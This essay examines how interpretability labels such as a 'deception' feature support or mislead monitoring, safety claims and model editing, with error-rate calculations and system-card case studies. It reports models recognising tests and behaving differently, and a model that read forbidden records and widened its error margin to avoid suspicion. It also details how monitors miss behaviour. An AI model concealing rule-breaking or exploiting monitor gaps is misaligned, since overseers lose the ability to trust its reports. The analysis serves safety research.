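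These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ in a single connection. The two inputs also have only four combinations, apart from small random noise, so rival descriptions can fit the same data, as with Goodman's emeralds. The number of explanations grew when the team made the networks larger and shrank as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. A language model is much larger and does far more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations would fit it. But more than one explanation met the criteria that researchers apply to language models, even with far more thorough testing than anyone could do on a large model.

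### Whether there is a right division

A best division may exist that nobody has found yet. The half of GPT-2's features that reappeared in nearly every run give this view some support. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many autoencoders and built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most. After brief further training, these were more stable than ordinary autoencoders and reconstructed the activations about as well. But a procedure can give nearly the same list every time while other reasonable procedures give different lists, as Kadir and Sonntag found with visual heads. Agreement between methods that make different assumptions would be stronger evidence, though EAP-IG and RelP often disagree even about which heads and MLP blocks matter.

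On another view, close to Dupré's, the right division depends on the question. Someone who wants to disable addition and leave other abilities intact has reason to work with neurons, while someone looking for what all tasks depend on should study the MLP blocks. This view fits the advice from Leask's team to choose a list size for each task. But it doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who asked one precise question about one network and found many answers. They suggest that having many answers may not matter if each is useful for prediction and control. Classical mechanics, for comparison, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. The comparison works only if the rival explanations of a network also agree on new inputs, and their agreement on the tested inputs doesn't guarantee that.

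Some computation may also have no parts worth naming. Dennett described a chess program that, according to a programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was a good summary of how the program played, but the program contained no such rule. The tendency came from many other rules acting together. If a language model has tendencies like this, researchers could still describe and predict them, but dividing the model more finely will not uncover a part for each one.

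A part can also have a definite role unrelated to the topic of the text, just as a counter in an ordinary computer program may record how many times a step has run. Automated labelling works by finding what passages of text have in common, so it would probably give such a part a misleading label or none.

Language models may still have nameable parts, despite the failures so far. Neurons might recur so rarely because each example draws on a different mixture of small contributions, or because the top 10% includes thousands of neurons that hardly matter. For now, the most useful view seems to be that the choice of unit depends on the question, provided that researchers treat the unit and the method as part of the claim and test that claim on new inputs.

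Heads remain reasonable units for some labels. "Copy suppression" describes most of what head 10.7 writes on ordinary text, and a smaller unit would not obviously give a better name. Smaller units could help with what the label leaves out, such as the unidentified signal that influences where the head attends. Dividing the head's QK circuit into channels and disabling them one at a time would be a good way to look for that signal.

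## What a wrong label does to oversight

Mislabelling head 10.7 would waste researchers' time but do little other harm. A wrong label does more harm when a developer relies on it for oversight, which means checking how a model behaves and preventing it from doing damage. Developers can watch a labelled component to monitor a running model, cite the component's activity in tests as evidence that the model is safe, and strengthen or suppress the component to change what the model does.

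Suppose a developer labels a sparse autoencoder feature "deception". The label is too broad if the feature responds only to some kinds of deception, and too narrow if the feature also responds to other things. The label may also hold only for certain inputs, or only for one version of the model. The table gives a wrong decision that each of these errors could lead to.

| Fault in the label | Monitoring | Safety claim | Editing |
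|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad: the feature responds to false statements but not to misleading omissions | Reviewers never look at replies that mislead by omission | The developer releases a model that misleads by omission, because the feature stayed inactive in tests | The developer suppresses the feature and assumes that omissions have stopped too |
| Too narrow: the feature also responds to fiction | Reviewers get so many alarms about stories that they raise the threshold and miss real lies | The developer holds back a harmless model because the test scenarios read like stories | The developer stops some lies but spoils the model's fiction |
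| Tied to certain inputs: the label holds in conversation but not in computer code | Reviewers trust a coding assistant that the monitor can't check | The developer approves a coding assistant on the strength of tests in conversation | The developer tests the edit in conversation and ships a coding assistant that it doesn't affect |
| True of one model: after more training, the feature tracks something else | Reviewers keep the old alarm and watch the wrong thing | The developer reuses the previous version's evidence | The developer applies the old edit and changes an unrelated behaviour |

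Reviewers can work around some of these faults once they know about them. For example, if they know that the feature responds to fiction, they can skip the alarms about stories. They cannot do the same with an edit, because it alters every reply before anyone reads it.

### Reasoning backwards from activity

Neuroscientists have long argued about the kind of inference that a monitor depends on. Poldrack discussed it as "reverse inference" in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Experimenters normally give people a task that involves some mental process and record which brain areas become active. In a reverse inference, they start from the active area and conclude that the process took place. For example, one team scanned people while they punished a partner who had cheated them. An area that earlier studies had linked to reward became active, and the team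 concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. That conclusion follows only if nothing except reward activates the area.

Poldrack accepted that such inferences can provide evidence and asked how much. He used Broca's area, which researchers associate with language, as a test case, with data from 3,222 comparisons in a database of brain-imaging studies. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity was therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it, a ratio statisticians call a Bayes factor. Someone who gave a task a 50% chance of involving language should raise that to 69% after seeing the area active. By a common convention, a factor below 3, like this one, is weak evidence, and one above 10 is strong.

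A well-known label for another brain area failed in the same way that the "deception" label fails if the feature also responds to fiction. Many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of "cognitive conflict" because tasks involving conflict activate it. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that researchers later found that effort activates it too, even without conflict. The paper still argues that calling every reverse inference invalid would be too pessimistic.

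The calculation for a deception monitor works the same way. Suppose the feature is active in 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones, and 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. If $D$ means that a reply is deceptive, $H$ that it is honest and $A$ that the feature is active, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(D \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(A \mid D)\,P(D) + P(A \mid H)\,P(H)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

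Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive. The feature is active in 90 of those and in 4,995 honest replies, so only about 1.8% of the replies it flags are deceptive. The Bayes factor is 18, which counts as strong evidence, but deception is so rare that a flagged reply is still probably honest. It would be sensible to send flagged replies to a reviewer, but suspending the model after a single flag would nearly always be a mistake.

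Poldrack points out that experimenters can strengthen a reverse inference by choosing tasks in which the process is likely to occur. A developer could similarly limit the monitor to situations where the model has something to gain by misleading people. If 1 in 20 replies is deceptive in those situations, 49% of the same feature's alarms will be correct.

Suppose that the 5% figure came from ordinary conversations, and that the feature is also active in 60% of honest replies that contain fiction. If a tenth of honest replies contain fiction, the feature is active in 10.5% of honest replies overall. The number of alarms roughly doubles, and the share of alarms that are correct falls to about 0.85%. On a storytelling service where every honest reply is fiction, that share falls to 0.15%, so an alarm barely raises the initial estimate of 0.1%. The feature is the same in all three cases, and a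 developer who measured its error rates in ordinary conversation would have no warning of the difference.

When the label is too broad, the monitor passes more deceptive replies than the developer expects. If the feature catches 90% of deceptive replies, only about 1 in 9,500 of the replies it passes is deceptive. If it responds only to outright false statements and catches 30%, the figure is about 1 in 1,360, not much better than the 1 in 1,000 that the developer could have assumed without a monitor. This fault is harder to notice than false alarms because nobody reviews the replies that the monitor passes.

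### Detecting harmful intent

Real error rates have to come from tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, which are simple classifiers, detect harmful intent in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Harmful intent here means that a user is asking the model for help with something harmful. The team trained the probes on the model's activations for prompts that people had already sorted into harmful and harmless.

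The final test was deliberately unlike the training data. Its prompts came from other collections, and some of the harmful requests were placed inside a kind of role-playing instruction that the probe was not trained on. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these prompts, which means that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a 99.9% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

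No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had expected a few meaningful features to carry over to new inputs better than a probe that could use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost relevant information.

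These results suggest that a monitor can work even if its label doesn't name a real kind. Smith and colleagues' probe worked on the test prompts, although they could not tell whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to find, or whether the probe combines many concepts into something that matches people's judgements.

But the probe could easily have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. In an early version of the experiment, the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the best features for separating the two groups responded to question marks. The team corrected this before training the final probes, and they think a probe would otherwise have learned the same shortcut. A developer using such a probe might have let harmful requests through because users phrased them as questions.

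The readable features were therefore useful for finding a fault in the data, even though they made worse monitors. They may not have been necessary, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods without autoencoders could find such faults about as well. It also reports that adding autoencoder features to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues mention one study in which features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, and another, by Apollo Research, in which linear probes were better at detecting deception. Smith's team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but kept autoencoders as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour.

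Even an AUROC of 0.999 does not reflect how common harmful prompts are. A probe with about that AUROC might catch 99% of harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, only 9% of the probe's alarms will be correct.

### Internal signals in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes several uses of internal signals, including looking for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes mention in their replies that they might be in a test, but Anthropic also wanted to find cases where they recognise this without saying so.

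The main tool was an activation verbalizer, which describes in ordinary language what a model's activations represent. In its automated audits, Anthropic applied it just before each reply and had another model judge whether the description mentioned a test. After removing scenarios that openly referred to evaluation, Anthropic found awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns, and the reply usually didn't mention it. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

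Anthropic checked this signal in two ways. It applied the verbalizer to 465 transcripts of real coding work, where a correct label should rarely apply, and found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns (about 0.3%). It also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with and without a statement that it was a test. The probe was "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic was more confident in the transcripts that both methods flagged.

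The coding transcripts are a useful control, but besides being real, they are less dramatic than the audits, where the model faced situations such as an order for weapons-grade uranium or a bank customer who might be suicidal. A verbalizer that tends to describe any dramatic situation as a test would produce much the same difference. Anthropic concedes that false signs of awareness could be more common in real use when the stakes are high. Real conversations about crime or suicide would be a better comparison.

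Agreement between two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. If a second detector were as good as the invented deception feature and its errors were independent, an alarm from both would raise the probability of deception from 1.8% to about 24%. If both detectors respond to fiction, the second would add much less.

Anthropic also monitored autoencoder features during episodes in which the model broke rules. In one, an earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records. While fixing another problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features with labels about cheating became active once the answer appeared. None of the worrying features was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took to suggest that the search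 was an accident.

The model's written reasoning included a discussion of how to make the margin of error look plausible, which is evidence of a cover-up apart from the features. The conclusion that the search was accidental relies on features staying inactive, which is informative only if at least one of them would have been active during a deliberate search. Anthropic could test that by collecting searches that a model had clearly planned to find forbidden information and checking whether any of the features were active.

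Written reasoning can't always serve as a check. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, notes that features for concealment and rule violation were often active when the reasoning showed no sign of either. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that about 24% of training episodes in certain coding environments showed hidden awareness of being graded, which was nearly always visible only through interpretability tools. Internal signals are most valuable in such cases, but their labels are also hardest to verify. One partial check is whether the label predicts a difference in behaviour. The hidden awareness reportedly went with changes in how the models presented their work, such as more hedging, but not with changes in the code itself.

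### Claiming that a model is safe

A developer who finds evaluation awareness will want to know whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic investigated this in an earlier version of the model by suppressing directions associated with recognising a test, being monitored, and acting differently under observation. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from operators and to assist misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) had already included similar experiments.

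The small effect on deception is reassuring if the suppression stopped the model from recognising tests. But Anthropic derived the directions from prompts that describe tests and monitoring, so they might capture the topic of testing more than the model's own suspicion. The model might also recognise a test by another route, much as backup heads take over when an experimenter removes the name movers. In either case, the model's behaviour would stay the same, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not depend on being tested. To rule this out, the developer could check whether other methods still find signs of awareness after the suppression.

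The claim that a model will never deceive anyone is even harder to support, because it requires knowing that nothing outside the labelled components can produce deception. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for bounds on how much the details that an interpretation leaves out could affect a model's behaviour. The approach would adapt techniques that physicists use to work out which small-scale details matter at larger scales. Developers can't yet calculate such bounds for a language model. Two autoencoders can also divide the same activations into different features, so whether "the deception feature stayed inactive" depends partly on which autoencoder the developer trained.

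Internal evidence can more easily show that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A few confirmed cases of concealment are enough to justify delaying a release, even if the list of features is incomplete. But inactive features, however many there are, don't support the conclusion that the model is safe unless the developer knows what those features would miss.

### Editing a feature with two roles

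Strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" can make a model less reckless, though an engineer reading the label would expect the opposite. Anthropic tested this on a transcript in which Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for login credentials. Suppressing the feature made the search less common, as expected, and the model did its task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also made the search less common, because the model more often identified the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

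Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. The ten emotions whose directions were most similar to the feature were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the similarity was slight, with a cosine of 0.13, and the refusals are better evidence that the feature represents a negative judgement.

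If the explanation is right, a developer who suppressed the feature everywhere to make the model safer might also weaken its refusals. The "factual recall heads" pose a similar danger, because strengthening them also suppresses correct facts in the prompt. In both cases, a prediction based on the label is reasonable in one setting and wrong in another. Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of steering features in Llama-3.1-8B also depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

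Further training can also make a label wrong. Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity had changed. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases explained a new behaviour better than the features did. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another outside summary of the card, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training. A label could be correct for that snapshot and wrong for the released model.

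### Whether a useful signal has to name something real

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. At present, people can discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that this sort of understanding is probably out of reach. They point out that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use may be a paragraph long. Such an explanation will leave out many rare cases, which are often where the risks are. They cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these accounted for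 less of the model's performance when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work with patterns of activity spread over many neurons, and to measure and adjust properties such as honesty directly. This avoids having to assign a function to each head or neuron, but it still requires reverse inference. Someone who calls a pattern "honesty" still has to find out what else produces it and how often it occurs during dishonest replies.

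Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more optimistic about understanding models. People built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things, which biologists have not given up on. Yet Potts concedes that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Potts would judge a model's risks mainly through adversarial testing of its behaviour, with internal analysis as support. The 2026 system cards strengthen the case for interpretability somewhat, because they report signs of concealment that written reasoning did not reveal.

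Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has moved away from trying to understand models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends judging methods by measurable tasks related to safety, and cites work on Claude Sonnet in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes as a boring technique that works and called for a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. This is a more modest aim than establishing a model's safety through interpretability alone.

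On this pragmatic view, a signal can be useful without naming a real kind. Doctors use fever to decide whom to examine, although many unrelated illnesses cause it. The argument is convincing for monitoring if the developer has measured the signal's error rates on the deployed model, using inputs like those it will receive, and if an alarm leads to a further check. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, such a monitor needs only an association between the signal and the behaviour.

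The argument applies to editing in a more limited way. Joshi and colleagues mention probes that accurately predict a behaviour even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change it. An engineer can still test an edit by its results without knowing what the component represents, but those results support only that edit, at that strength, on that kind of input.

The pragmatic approach suits safety claims least, because they usually cover situations nobody has tested. A developer may want to claim that a model would not deceive people even when it has much more freedom than in any test. The signal's past accuracy supports this claim only if the signal is likely to keep tracking deception under the new conditions. The best reason to expect that would be evidence that the signal and the deception share a cause inside the model, as they would if the label named a real kind.

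Bali and colleagues call consistency between training runs a prerequisite for scalable oversight. That seems too strict when a developer builds and tests a monitor on the only model it will be used on, because a label that is true only of that model can be good enough. Their condition is more reasonable when someone applies a label from a published study to a model trained separately.

### Checks before relying on a label

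The developer should first decide what an alarm will lead to, since more false alarms are acceptable if the only result is further review. They should then measure how often the component is active in examples with and without the behaviour. The examples without it should include cases that are easily confused with it. For deception, these would be fiction, role-play, and honest discussions of fraud. The developer can then combine the two rates with an estimate of how common the behaviour is to calculate what share of alarms will be correct.

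The number of examples matters, particularly when the behaviour is rare. A feature that is active in all 30 deceptive test replies might still miss nearly one in ten deceptive replies. To be reasonably sure that it gives false alarms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest replies, the developer needs about 3,000 honest replies with no alarms. Missed cases matter more when a safety claim relies on inactive features, and the developer should count them in varied examples that were not used to find or name the component.

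A linear probe and a plain reading of the model's text are good comparisons for the labelled component. If either performs as well, the component adds little, unless the two make different mistakes. The developer should also look for shortcuts in the test data, like the question marks in DeepMind's early experiment, and set aside whole categories of input for the final test, because testing only on reworded training examples would not reveal that a label works in conversation but fails in code.

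Before editing a component, the developer should strengthen and suppress it at several levels, and compare the results with changes of the same size in random directions. The tests should cover abilities the edit is not supposed to affect. For the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the tests would need to include requests the model should refuse.

The developer needs to repeat all of these checks after each training run, including short runs that adapt an existing model, and after training a new autoencoder, even if the model is unchanged. There may be little time for this. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic allowed 24 hours for alignment testing before it made Mythos Preview available in its internal tools for autonomous work. A developer on a similar schedule would need to prepare the test examples and set the acceptable error rates before training ends, then switch off any monitor or edit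 that no longer meets those rates.
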